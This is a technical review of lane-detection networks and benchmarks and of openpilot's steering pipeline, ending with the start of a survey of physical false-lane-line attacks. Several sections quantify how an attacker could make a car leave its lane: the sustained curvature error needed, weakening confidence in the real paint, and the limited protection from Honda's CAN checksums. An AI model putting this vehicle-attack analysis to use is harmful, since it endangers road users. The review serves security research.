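The contest data became a standard benchmark. It has 6,408 clips of US motorway driving, each 20 frames long, with only the last frame labelled. The scoring compares predicted and labelled lines at fixed image rows. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the label, and a line counts as found if at least 85 per cent of its points are correct. The main score, accuracy, is the share of labelled points that the detector predicts correctly.

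With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which gives the 1,280-pixel-wide image a field of view of about 65 degrees, 20 pixels cover 0.2 m at a distance of 10 m and 1 m at 50 m. In *PolyLaneNet*, Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the correct labels of the test images to test how much error the 20-pixel rule allows. These lines scored 96.22 per cent, compared with 96.53 for the winner of the contest.

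Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017), who built that winning detector, introduced a harder benchmark, CULane, in *Spatial As Deep*. They took 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of video recorded by six cars in Beijing. The test images fall into a normal category and eight difficult ones, such as crowded roads, night and roads with no visible line. Annotators marked up to four lines per image and continued them behind vehicles and across worn stretches when the context showed their position.

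CULane's scoring draws each line as a ribbon 30 pixels wide and divides the area that the predicted and labelled ribbons share by the area that they cover together. The prediction is correct if this ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), exceeds 0.5. For two upright parallel ribbons, that allows a sideways shift of 10 pixels. A stricter threshold of 0.75, which later papers also report, allows about 4. The final score is

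F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of predicted lines that are correct and the recall R is the share of labelled lines that the detector finds.

Neither score was designed for steering. Sato and Chen point out that a detected line parallel to the real one would still keep the car centred, even if more than 20 pixels off, and that points near the car should count for more than distant ones. The scores also weight all lines equally, although mistaking the next lane's far line for the car's own would pull the car sideways. Tests in which the detector steers a simulated car can therefore rank detectors quite differently.

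### A label for every pixel

Pan and colleagues' detector, SCNN, outputs four maps of the image, one for each of the lines nearest the car. Each map gives every pixel a probability that the line runs through it. A small additional network estimates the probability that each line exists. If it is above 0.5, the software picks the most probable pixel in every twentieth row of that line's map and joins these points with a smooth curve. Since each line has its own map, the software needs no extra step to tell the lines apart.

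An ordinary convolutional network often leaves a gap where a car hides the line. SCNN passes information along the image to close these gaps. It processes the features of the top row and adds the result to the second row, then processes the updated second row and adds the result to the third, and so on to the bottom. It repeats the procedure upwards, to the right and to the left, so that a visible piece of line can help the network detect a hidden one. This raised the F1 score on CULane from 63.2 to 71.6 per cent, and from 34.0 to 43.4 per cent on roads with no visible line, but it slowed the network to 7.5 frames per second.

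Fixed maps cause trouble during a lane change, when a painted line has to move from one map to another. *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (Neven, De Brabandere and colleagues, 2018) describes LaneNet, which avoids this by using a single map of all line pixels and four extra numbers for each pixel. Training pulls the numbers of pixels on the same line to within 0.5 of their average and pushes the averages of different lines at least 3 apart. The software then picks any line pixel, groups it with all the others whose numbers are close to its own, and repeats until no line pixels remain. Each group is one line. The method can find any number of lines and ran at about 50 frames per second. Its training labels also continue where parked cars hide a line or the paint has faded.

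This family of methods, called segmentation, uses most of its computation on background pixels. Even so, it has reached production cars. Sato and Chen cite a reverse-engineering study that found it in a Tesla Model S.

### One cell per row

A lane line normally crosses each row of the image only once. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) uses this fact in a method called Ultra Fast Lane Detection. The method divides selected rows into cells and, for each line, chooses one cell per row or a "no line here" option. On CULane, with four lines, 28 rows and 150 cells per row, the network computes about 17,000 values per image, compared with 1.15 million for segmentation. The fastest version processed 322 frames per second.

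Each line has its own set of outputs, so the lines are again separated automatically. The software calculates a line's position within a row as the average of all cell positions, weighted by their probabilities, so the result can fall between two cells. The network bases each prediction on features of the whole image, so the other lines, the shape of the road and the direction of nearby cars can help place a hidden line. Two additional training penalties favour continuous, nearly straight lines.

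The design seems to produce too many lines, though. For *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*, Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) ran the design's published code on TuSimple and found that about 19 per cent of the predicted lines were false, compared with under 4 per cent for the smaller versions of their own detector. Rows also work poorly for describing a line that runs almost horizontally across the image. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (Qin, Zhang and Li, 2022) presents a second version that uses columns as well.

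### Anchor lines and the problem of ranking them

That rival detector, LaneATT, begins with 1,000 fixed straight lines, or anchors, which enter the image from the left, right or bottom edge at various angles. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score, a length and up to 72 sideways offsets that bend the anchor into the shape of the lane line. Several anchors usually end up on the same painted line, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes any others whose average distance from it is small, a step called non-maximum suppression.

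To help locate hidden lines, LaneATT adds a weighted mixture of all the other anchors' features to each anchor's own, so a clear left line can help locate a covered right one. This raised F1 on CULane by only 0.9 points, while reading image features along the whole anchor instead of at a single point raised it by nearly 12.

*CLRNet: Cross Layer Refinement Network for Lane Detection* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes the anchors adjustable and refines them in three rounds. The first round uses coarse features, which cover enough of the scene to distinguish a lane line from another long white marking. The later rounds use finer features to place the line precisely. During training, CLRNet also scores how much the entire predicted line overlaps the labeled one, instead of treating each point separately.

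To find the source of the remaining errors, Honda and Uchida (2023) kept the lines predicted by a trained CLRNet unchanged in *CLRerNet* and replaced only their confidence scores with each line's true overlap with the labels. F1 rose from 80.86 to 98.47 per cent. The right line was almost always among the candidates, but its score was too low or a wrong candidate had a higher one. Their improved training brought the scores closer to the true overlap, but raised F1 by only 0.26 points. This suggests that an attacker may only need to raise the score of a wrong candidate that the network already produces.

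### Predicting the curve itself

PolyLaneNet outputs curves directly instead of points. For each line, it predicts the four coefficients of a cubic that gives the horizontal position in the image as a function of the row, along with a confidence score and the row where the line begins. It also predicts the height of the horizon, which limits how far up the image all the lines can extend. Each set of coefficients already describes a separate line, so the software only has to discard those with a confidence below 0.5.

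PolyLaneNet produces a whole, smooth line even when the line is half hidden, and it is fast, at 115 frames per second. But each coefficient affects the whole line, so one wrong coefficient can bend it everywhere. Tabelini and colleagues found PolyLaneNet very accurate close to the car and less accurate towards the horizon. They suspected that it had learned to favour straight lines because most lines in the training data are nearly straight. Its accuracy on TuSimple was 93.36 per cent, lower than perfectly placed straight lines would score. Sato and Chen classed openpilot's network as the same type of method.

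### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table gives F1 scores on CULane in per cent. Scores for Ultra Fast come from Qin and colleagues' paper, and the rest come from Honda and Uchida's comparison. PolyLaneNet's paper has no CULane result.

| Detector | All | Normal | Crowded | Night | Curve | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (2017) | 71.6 | 90.6 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Ultra Fast, larger version (2020) | 72.3 | 90.7 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 44.4 |
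| LaneATT, middle version (2020) | 76.7 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
| CLRNet (2022) | 80.5 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 54.6 |
| CLRerNet, longer training (2023) | 81.4 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 57.3 |

Progress on this benchmark has since almost stopped. *GFSR* (2026) reports 81.46 per cent, 0.34 points more than CLRerNet with standard training. CLRerNet with longer training averaged 81.43 three years earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between training runs, and is about level with GFSR at the stricter threshold (65.06 against 65.01). On TuSimple, Tabelini and colleagues judged the scores saturated in 2020, when LaneATT reached an F1 of 96.77 per cent.

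Inconsistent or inaccurate labels probably account for part of the remaining gap on CULane. Where the road has no visible marking, annotators have to guess where the line is, and Honda and Uchida expect these guesses to be inconsistent. The dataset survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also found labelled curves that were not smooth or did not follow the paint, and a network trained on such curves learns the wrong geometry.

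Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. CurveLanes has 150,000 images, over 90 per cent of them with curved lanes, according to *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025). GFSR scores 87.35 per cent on it. Another benchmark has separate categories for hills, night and extreme weather. *PoseDriver* (2026) leads on it with 63.6 per cent overall and 58.3 per cent in extreme weather.

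High scores also depend on test images that resemble the training images. *DiffusionLane* (2025) lists results for detectors trained on one kind of data and tested on another without adaptation. In these tests, about 34 per cent of the lines Ultra Fast predicted were false, and it missed between 23 and 28 per cent of the real lines.

### From flat images to 3D lanes and online maps

All these detectors find lines in the image, and the conversion to metres usually assumes a flat road. On slopes that assumption fails, and a fixed bird's-eye view can map points near the horizon to infinity. To address this, Neven and colleagues trained a second small network to compute a new perspective for each image that makes the lines easy to fit. For cubic curves, the mean squared error fell from 9.42 to 5.99 square pixels, and no points were lost. The new perspective need not be a true view from above,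 so distances in it are not necessarily in metres.

3D lane detection handles hills more directly by predicting each line's height as well as its position. Qin and colleagues cite 3D-LaneNet (2019) as a method for ground that is not flat. Later, Anchor3DLane++ moved the anchors from the image into three-dimensional space, according to *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026). The output is a line in metres, but the network still estimates the distances from what it learned in training.

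Online map construction goes further by mapping the road around the car as it drives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. A network combines images from cameras on all sides of the car into one bird's-eye view. Early versions labelled each cell of this view, much as segmentation labels pixels. Newer ones, such as VectorMapNet and MapTR, directly output lists of points that describe lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. Companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted the technique.

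These networks also fill gaps with the usual road shapes. Lou and colleagues tested 100 scenes in which one road edge turns away while the other continues straight, as at a fork. Without any interference, MapTR drew 31 of them as symmetric roads and VectorMapNet drew 60 that way. Predicting how lanes connect is even harder. *TopoCurve* (2026) does this and also describes each lane as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve set by a few control points. It has the best result on the OpenLane-V2 benchmark, with an overall score of 50.6 out of 100 and 33.9 for finding the lanes.

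### Fitting a curve by least squares

In the classic chain, the detector delivers points and the controller needs an offset, a heading and a curvature. Least squares provides them by choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances to the points. For a quadratic

y = a + bx + cx²

with x the distance ahead and y the distance to the left, a is the offset at the car, b the heading and, for small angles, 2c the curvature.

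Suppose a lane line runs straight ahead and the detector reports points on it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m. Every y should be zero, but the farthest point is 0.5 m too far left. With the 1,000-pixel camera, that is an error of 10 pixels, half the TuSimple tolerance.

The arithmetic is simpler if distances are counted from the middle point in steps of 10 m, so that u = (x − 30) / 10 takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The curve becomes y = A + Bu + Cu², and the quantity to minimise is

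S = Σ (yᵢ − A − Buᵢ − Cuᵢ²)²

At the minimum, a small change in A, B or C no longer alters S. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

5A + 10C = Σyᵢ = 0.5

10B = Σuᵢyᵢ = 1

10A + 34C = Σuᵢ²yᵢ = 2

The 5 is the number of points, and 10 and 34 are the sums of u² and u⁴. The sums of u and u³ are zero because the points lie symmetrically. The solution is B = 0.1, C = 1/14 and A = −0.043. Converted back to metres, the curve is

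y = 0.30 − 0.033x + 0.00071x²

and its curvature is 0.0014 per metre, a bend with a radius of 700 m on a road that is perfectly straight.

At 30 m/s, such a bend requires a sideways acceleration of 1.3 m/s², which means turning the example car's steering wheel by 3.3 degrees. A persistent curvature error of 0.00026 per metre takes the car out of its lane before an average driver reacts, and this error is more than five times as large. Misplacing the last point by 9 cm, less than two pixels, would be enough to reach that critical value. If the software averages the left and right lines and only one of them is wrong, the point would have to be 18 cm out of place.

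The car's response depends on which part of the curve the controller uses. At the car, the fitted curve is 0.30 m to the left of the real line and points almost two degrees to the right, before bending left further ahead. Pure pursuit with a look-ahead of 30 m would hardly react, because the curve is only 4 cm off at that distance. With a look-ahead of 50 m, it would steer left with a curvature of 0.00035 per metre, again above the critical value.

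An error of 0.5 m in the nearest point would change the curvature just as much, but at 10 m that error spans 50 pixels, and a good detector is rarely off by that much. A detector can easily be off by half a metre at the far end of the line, where the same distance spans fewer pixels.

The bad point is also hard to spot afterwards. Because it is an end point, no point beyond it keeps the curve from bending towards it. The curve passes within 6 cm of it but misses the correct point at 40 m by 13 cm, so a check for the largest misfit would flag the wrong point.

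A more flexible curve can make the error larger. Neven and colleagues found that cubics fitted real lanes much better than quadratics, but a cubic through the same five points has a curvature of 0.0061 per metre at the car, a bend to the right with a radius of 165 m. Detectors usually supply many more than five points, so independent errors largely cancel. But a false marking or a dip of the car's nose shifts all the distant points together, and extra points do not correct that shift.

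### Weights, confidence and memory

One remedy is to give distant points less weight by multiplying each squared distance in S by a factor wᵢ. If the detector's error in pixels is the same everywhere, its error in metres grows in proportion to distance from the car, so the statistically sensible weight is 1/x². In the example, this lowers the false curvature from 0.0014 to 0.0009 per metre and halves the false offset at the car. The improvement is modest because the last point, even with little weight, is still the only evidence about the road at 50 m.

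A network can also learn the weights used in the fit. The paper on map localization credits Van Gansbeke and colleagues with the first model to predict lane lines through a weighted least-squares fit. The fit has an exact formula, and software can calculate its derivatives, so training can adjust the network to reduce the error in the final curve.

Weighting points by the network's confidence works better than weighting them by distance, if the confidence is reliable. If the network rated the last point as five times more uncertain than the others, the point's weight would be 1/25 and the false curvature would drop to 0.0004. But LaneATT and its successors give only one score for a whole line, and Honda and Uchida found in an experiment that these scores were the weakest part of the output. A score per line can still help when the software averages the left and right lines. If the good line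 scores 0.9 and the bad one 0.3, using the scores as weights means the bad line contributes a quarter of its error instead of half.

Memory across frames helps reduce intermittent errors, as it did in Dickmanns's Kalman filter. Some networks have this memory built in. *CurveFormer++* (2024) carries its curve estimates from one frame to the next, and *Lightweight Spatiotemporal Highway Lane Detection via 3D-ResNet and PINet with ROI-Aware Attention* (2026) processes several frames at once.

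Tracking is less effective against lasting errors. In tests with false lines made of sunlight, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) found that Kalman tracking stopped the software from accepting the false line in 58.5 to 68 per cent of the cases where it otherwise would have. A false line that stays in place on the road moves towards the car from frame to frame just as a real one does, so tracking can confirm it.

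## 2016–2021: one production pipeline from camera frame to steering command

openpilot was the only production lane centering system with open code when Sato and colleagues studied it, and most attack research has used it. The company comma.ai develops it for a small device with a camera, which owners fix behind the windscreen. The device steers through the driver-assistance electronics that the car already has. Sato and colleagues counted more than 80 supported car models, and they mainly tested version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

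About 20 background processes run on the device. DESOSA's *From Vision to Architecture* (2020), a student analysis of the code, traces an image through these processes. One process publishes the camera frames, a second runs the neural network on them and a third plans the steering. A fourth turns the plan into commands for the particular car, and a fifth sends these to a separate circuit board, the panda, which puts them on the CAN bus. The planner receives lines and confidence values but no image, much like the controllers that carmakers connected to Mobileye's sealed camera units.

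The network and the planner run 20 times a second, so a car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m between frames. The control process runs 100 times a second, so it takes five steps per frame.

### Calibration and cropping

Carmakers install their cameras in a known position, but openpilot users attach theirs by hand. If the camera points one degree to the left, a spot 30 m straight ahead of the car appears half a metre too far to the right.

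The software finds the mounting angle from the car's own motion. A small network compares two frames and estimates how the camera moved between them. On average a car travels in the direction in which it points, so a camera that seems to drift sideways must be pointing to one side. Let tₓ be the estimated movement forwards, t_y to the right and t_z downwards, all measured along the camera's own axes. Fontana (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars and Openpilot*, which examines the code of version 0.8.7 from July 2021, gives the angles as

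yaw = arctan(t_y / tₓ)

pitch = −arctan(t_z / tₓ)

A movement of 1 m forwards and 1.7 cm to the right means the camera points one degree to the left. Single estimates are noisy, so the software averages them in blocks of 100 frames. It needs at least five blocks (25 seconds at 20 frames a second) and works best with 50 (a little over four minutes) or more. Until calibration is complete, the control process ignores the network's predictions.

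A slow average like this corrects for the camera's mounting angle but not for brief movements of the car. When braking tips the nose down by half a degree, the network still receives the tilted image and can correct for the tilt only as well as it learned to from other drives.

With the angles known, the software redraws each frame as a standard camera pointing straight ahead would have recorded it. A point on a flat road, X metres ahead and Y metres to the side, appears at the pixel (u, v) given by

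s(u, v, 1)ᵀ = K [r₁ r₂ t] (X, Y, 1)ᵀ

K contains the focal length and the optical centre. The columns r₁ and r₂ come from the camera's rotation, t gives its position, and s is a scale factor. The third rotation column drops out because it multiplies a point's height, which is zero on a flat road. The software applies the relation to both the real camera and the standard one to find where each pixel of the new picture lies in the old one.

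The flat-road assumption causes less error here than in a bird's-eye view. If the real and standard cameras are in the same position, the calculation only rotates the view, which is also correct for hills and other cars. If their heights differ, the result is exact only for the road surface. The network then receives an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high, still in the driver's perspective. Anything outside this image has no effect on the steering in that frame.

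### A network with a memory

The network in version 0.7.0 had about 3.8 million adjustable weights, compared with the 4,950 connections in Pomerleau's ALVINN. Its input was each picture plus 512 numbers that one of its middle layers had produced for the previous frame. These numbers carry information forward, so the output can still include a line that a lorry briefly hides.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates this memory. For each stored number h, the standard form is

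h_new = (1 − z)h_old + zh̃

where h̃ is a candidate value that depends on the current picture and on the memory. The gate z lies between 0 and 1. It does the same work as the gain in Dickmanns's Kalman filter, but a GRU computes z with weights learned in training, and nobody can read off in advance how it will react to a picture unlike any in the training data.

According to Sato and colleagues, the older version 0.5.9 had 1.6 million weights in 49 layers and a simpler kind of memory, which tends to give the most recent inputs too much influence. Version 0.6.6 already had a GRU and was slightly larger than 0.7.0, with 4.2 million weights in 124 layers.

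For steering, the network output three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line and a path. The path was a prediction of where a person would steer, learned from recordings of people driving. Each curve had 192 points, one for every metre ahead of the car, each with a sideways position and an uncertainty. With one confidence score per curve, that makes (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers. At 30 m/s, the farthest point was 6.4 seconds away.

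The software then fitted a cubic to each curve. Distant points can distort such a fit badly, and the 142 points beyond 50 m made up three quarters of the total. The software could use each point's uncertainty to give the distant ones less weight.

### Blending lane lines with the predicted path

The planner had three opinions about where to drive. The left line, moved half a lane width to the right, gives one estimate of the lane centre. The right line, moved to the left, gives another, and the predicted path is the third. Sato and colleagues describe the desired path in version 0.7.0 as an average of the three, weighted by confidence. Fontana reproduces the code from version 0.8.7, which first combines the two lines:

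y_lane = (p_L y_L + p_R y_R) / (p_L + p_R)

Here p_L and p_R are the confidence scores, and y_L and y_R are the two estimates of the centre. (The code adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A second formula mixes in the predicted path:

p = p_L + p_R − p_L p_R

y_desired = p y_lane + (1 − p) y_path

If the two scores were independent probabilities, p would be the chance that at least one of the lines exists. On a well-marked road with both scores at 0.9, p is 0.99 and the predicted path has a weight of 1 per cent. On worn paint with both scores at 0.2, the path's weight is 64 per cent.

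For example, suppose the road is straight and one lane line is false. At 30 m ahead, the false line puts the lane centre 40 cm too far to the left, while the other line and the predicted path are correct.

| Confidence in the true line | Confidence in the false line | Weight of the predicted path | Error in the desired path at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% | 20 cm |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 7% | 9 cm |
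| 0.3 | 0.9 | 7% | 28 cm |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 64% | 7 cm |

An error of about 12 cm at this distance corresponds to the critical curvature of 0.00026 per metre. The blend helps when the network assigns low confidence to the false line, but does harm when it assigns low confidence to the true one. An attacker therefore gains by making the real paint harder to recognise as well as by adding false markings. On a clearly marked road, a correct predicted path gives almost no protection.

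One network produces all three estimates from the same picture and the same memory, so they are not independent, and an alteration that distorts one may well distort the others. During lane changes, the version Fontana examined ignored the lane lines and followed only the predicted path. Later versions stopped using lane lines for steering altogether.

### Choosing a steering angle with MPC

openpilot's first releases steered by pure pursuit. By 2019 the planner used model predictive control (MPC). Rotella, in *OpenPilot Autonomous Driving Stack*, a set of notes on an earlier version, identifies the tools as ACADO, which generates code for such problems, and qpOASES, which solves them.

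The controller needs a description of the car's state complete enough to predict its motion. In a later version, a test of which Qodo reproduces, the state consists of the position (x, y), heading and curvature. In 2019 it included the steering angle instead of the curvature. Sato and colleagues list the inputs as the desired path, current speed and current steering angle. Since the path starts at the car, the position and heading start near zero in every frame. The bicycle model predicts how they change for any sequence of steering movements.

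Many sequences would roughly follow the path, so the controller scores them. *Model predictive control algorithm*, which documents the open-source driving software Autoware, gives the usual cost:

J = (Y − Y_ref)ᵀQ(Y − Y_ref) + (U − U_ref)ᵀR(U − U_ref)

Y contains the predicted states over the next few seconds, and Y_ref contains the states needed to follow the path. U contains the commands, and U_ref contains the commands that would hold the car steady. The weights in Q penalise lateral offset and heading error, and those in R penalise steering effort. Raising Q makes the car follow the path more closely, while raising R makes the ride smoother.

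A much reduced version can be solved by hand. The car travels straight at 30 m/s when the desired path suddenly bends to the left with a curvature of 0.001 per metre. After two seconds, or 60 m, the path is 1.8 m to the left. Let the controller choose only one number u, the rate at which the car's own curvature grows. After two seconds the car has then moved v²ut³/6 = 1,200u metres to the left. With a weight of one on the final offset and a weight r on the effort,

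J = (1,200u − 1.8)² + ru²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = 1,200 × 1.8 / (1,200² + r)

With no penalty on effort, u is 0.0015 per metre per second. If r equals 1,200², u is half as large. The controller applies the plan for only 50 milliseconds, until the next frame brings a new path and the calculation starts again. In that time the curvature grows to at most 0.000075 per metre, and the example car's steering wheel turns by at most 0.17 degrees. A false bend that lasts for a single frame therefore produces at most 7.5 per cent of its curvature in this example, even before any limit on the steering applies.

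The search also has constraints. Each predicted state must follow from the previous one according to the bicycle model, so the plan cannot contain a sideways jump, and the steering must stay within the car's physical limits. The search does not check whether the path matches the road, so a smooth false bend satisfies every constraint and is penalized no more than a real one.

Autoware's design differs from openpilot's. Autoware Foundation's *MPC Lateral Controller* offers several bicycle models, one of which includes steering delay. Autoware's separate path optimiser treats collision avoidance as a soft constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty. Its only hard constraint holds the path points near the car to their positions on the previous path. openpilot's MPC also reused its previous solution, but according to Sato and colleagues only as a starting guess, which speeds up the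 search without tying the new plan to the old one.

### From steering angle to torque

The planner's steering angle is accurate only if its model of the car is accurate. According to Fontana's account of the code, the software estimates the steering ratio, the tyre stiffness and the offset between the sensor's reading and the true straight-ahead position while driving. A banked road also produces an apparent offset, because the car drifts downhill with the wheel straight. In one sharply banked turn that comma.ai recorded, this apparent offset was almost 4 degrees, more than six times the error that takes the example car out of its lane before an average driver reacts.

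Most of the supported cars accept no steering angle as a command. They accept a torque, so the control process has to keep adjusting the torque until the measured angle matches the desired one. The usual method was a PID controller without its third term:

torque = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt

where e is the difference between the desired and the measured angle. The second term matters in bends, where the tyres pull the wheel back towards straight. Suppose that holding a bend takes 20 per cent of the available torque and K_P is 10 per cent per degree. With the first term alone, the wheel would settle 2 degrees short of the desired angle. The accumulated error keeps growing until the gap has closed.

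Some car models did not respond well to this, and by 2019 the code contained two alternatives. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the same kind of cost function as MPC but leaves out the limits, so its gains can be computed in advance. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) compares the steering wheel's measured acceleration with the required acceleration and adjusts the torque to correct the difference. All three controllers follow the angle they receive even if it is wrong, and better tuning only makes them follow it more precisely.

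### The message on the CAN bus

The controller outputs a number between −1 and 1, which make-specific code converts into a message for the car. For the Acura ILX, Rotella found that the software multiplies this number by 3,840 and limits the result to ±3,840, so a tenth of the maximum torque becomes 384. The five-byte message, numbered 0xE4, contains the torque value, a steering-request bit, a counter and a checksum.

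Carmakers do not publish these formats. Owners worked out many of them by recording the traffic in their own cars, and Fontana's history of the project shows that such volunteers contributed most new entries in the shared database. Because openpilot adds no motor of its own, the car must already have steering assistance that accepts commands.

*openpilot Safety*, an early document from the project, describes Honda's counter and checksum as protection against corrupted and replayed messages. They protect against accidental corruption and replay but do little to stop a deliberate sender, because openpilot itself calculates valid values for both, and any other device on the same bus could do the same.

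### The panda, torque limits and the driver

All the steps described so far run on a device much like a phone, which comma.ai does not rely on for safety. The panda sits between this device and the car, and has its own microcontroller and a much smaller program. Its main rule, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, is that steering commands may pass only when a variable called "controls_allowed" is set. Switching on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake clears it. In the standard version, pressing the accelerator also clears it. The driver can therefore end the automatic steering by pressing a pedal, even if the software on the device has crashed or is sending faulty commands.

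The panda also limits the commands it lets through. For Toyota, *openpilot Safety* gives a maximum of 1,500 torque units in either direction and a minimum of 1.5 seconds for the command to rise from zero to that maximum. At 100 steps a second, the command can rise by 10 units per step, or 50 units per camera frame, which is a thirtieth of the maximum. The command may also exceed the motor's actual torque by no more than 350 units, so it cannot build up while the motor lags behind and then take effect all at once. Toyota's own steering unit ignores values above 1,500, and Honda's limits the torque to a very small amount regardless of the value in the message.

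These last limits matter because a power steering motor can be stronger than the driver. openpilot uses only the messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, so the manufacturer's limits also apply to it. In 2018 comma.ai required that a driver be able to correct the steering with less than 3 newton metres of extra torque. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, this is a force of 16 newtons, about a third of what UN Regulation 79 permits.

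*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* concludes that none of the functional safety depends on the neural network, so users may experiment with it freely. This is correct in a narrow sense, but it also means that the panda contributes nothing when the network is wrong, because it has no information about the lane. It checks the size of a command, how fast the command changes and whether the driver has switched the system on. A command that steadily pulls the car towards the verge can pass all of these checks.

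The same document calls doing nothing "always a safe option" for a Level 2 system. Whether it is safe depends heavily on the driver. If the system stops steering in a bend of 500 m radius at 30 m/s and the car continues straight, the car is 0.735 m off its line after 0.9 seconds. The wheel takes a moment to straighten, which adds a little time, but probably not enough for a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds. openpilot therefore also monitors the driver, using a camera and detecting hands on the wheel.

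### One faulty frame, and then several

The limits seem most effective against a brief fault. If a single frame causes the planner to output a steering wheel angle of 90 degrees at 45 mph, the wheel turns by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame, because each of the five control steps in between can turn it by no more than 0.25 degrees.

In the example car, each step adds 0.044 m/s² of sideways acceleration at this speed. Sato and colleagues state a maximum drift of 0.3 mm, which is roughly how far the car would move if the whole 1.25 degrees came at once. With the five steps spread over the 50 milliseconds, the car moves only about 0.12 mm.

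The error outlasts the false frame because the wheel is still turned when the next frame arrives. If that frame is correct, the wheel needs five more steps to return. By then the car is 0.6 mm off its line and moving sideways at about a centimetre per second, which the following frames correct without anyone noticing. Some of the false frame may also survive in the network's memory. The steering limit makes a single-frame attack harmless. Sato and colleagues point out that neither the network's memory nor the MPC would be enough on its own to stop a sufficiently strong one.

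A demand that lasts is another matter. The wheel then turns at 25 degrees per second, the sideways acceleration grows steadily, and the drift increases with the cube of time. At 45 mph:

| Faulty frames in a row | Duration | Steering wheel angle | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.25° | 0.1 mm |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.5° | 0.7 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 6.25° | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 12.5° | 9 cm |
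| 20 | 1 s | 25° | 73 cm |

On a narrow local road, a car leaves its lane after drifting 0.285 m, which takes 0.73 seconds, or about 15 frames. In 2018, comma.ai required that the driver have at least one second before a completely wrong steering command moved the car significantly. By that standard, the limit is barely adequate on a wide lane at 45 mph and too loose at 30 m/s, where the car would be 0.735 m off its line after 0.77 seconds.

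These figures are for a car whose limit applies to the steering angle. Sato and colleagues used recordings from a Toyota RAV4, and *openpilot Safety* lists torque limits for Toyotas instead. How far a given torque turns the wheel depends on the speed, the tyres and the driver's grip, so the distances in the table are not measurements of that car. The conclusion about a single frame still holds, because the torque limits allow only a thirtieth of the maximum torque in 50 milliseconds.

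An attacker needs only 0.6 degrees at the steering wheel to reach the critical curvature of 0.00026 per metre. The system can apply that angle in three control steps, so a limit on how fast the steering angle can change does not prevent the attack. The difficulty is sustaining the error for 2.5 seconds, or 50 consecutive frames, while the car moves and the camera image changes.

Over those 50 frames the controller also steers against the growing offset. Pure pursuit with a look-ahead of 30 m can serve as a simple stand-in for the MPC. If the false path in every frame starts at the true lane centre beside the car and bends away with a curvature of 0.00026 per metre, the car drifts only 12 cm before its offset cancels the false bend at the goal point. To hold the car 0.735 m from the centre, the attacker would have to increase the false curvature to 0.0016 per metre or falsify the offset too,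 so that the path seems to start wherever the car is.

An error therefore has to persist and usually has to grow as the car moves sideways. An alteration designed for one camera frame may stop working once the car has moved half a metre, because the camera then has a different view of it. Sato and colleagues dealt with this in their road patch study by calculating the car's motion along with the patch.

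### What other makers' systems share

Sato and colleagues regard openpilot's sequence of steps, its use of PID or MPC and its cap on steering changes as typical of production systems. In Europe, UN Regulation 79 requires carmakers to limit how quickly sideways acceleration builds up. openpilot sends its commands to the same steering units as the factory systems in Hondas and Toyotas and, according to *openpilot Safety*, stays within the same limits.

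The middle of the chain is much harder to check because outsiders cannot look up how a closed system weights its lane lines, whether it blends in a predicted path, how long its network's memory lasts or how strongly its controller reacts to a sudden bend. The system may also compare the camera's path with a map or the tracks of other cars and reject it if they disagree. Reverse engineering has revealed a few of these details for individual Teslas, but a software update can change them.

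Sato and colleagues justify their choice of openpilot partly by citing reports that it drives about as well as Tesla Autopilot and GM Super Cruise. This makes it a relevant target, but systems that perform similarly on ordinary roads may fail differently on manipulated ones. The only other production networks available to them for testing the attack were older versions of openpilot.

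## 2018–2021: attacks with false lane lines

Three of the first four research projects on false lane lines tested Tesla's Autopilot, a closed system, on real cars. The fourth used neural networks in a driving simulator. In all four, marks on the road changed how the car steered, although the researchers thought few drivers would mistake some of those marks for a lane.

### Black lines in a simulator

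In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the roads of CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose black lines because these resemble tyre marks and mean nothing to a human driver. They attacked two end-to-end models supplied with the simulator, one trained to imitate human driving and the other trained by trial and error with rewards. Both models turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, so they were closer to Pomerleau's ALVINN than to a production lane centering system.

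The attack was black-box, meaning the researchers could run the networks as often as they liked but did not use their internals. They tried many patterns and kept those that changed the steering most. The tests were closed-loop and lasted 6 to 10 simulated seconds each. In a right-hand bend they tried 375 pairs of parallel lines, and some pairs made the car crash. Left-hand bends and straight roads were harder to attack. Some patterns worked against both networks.

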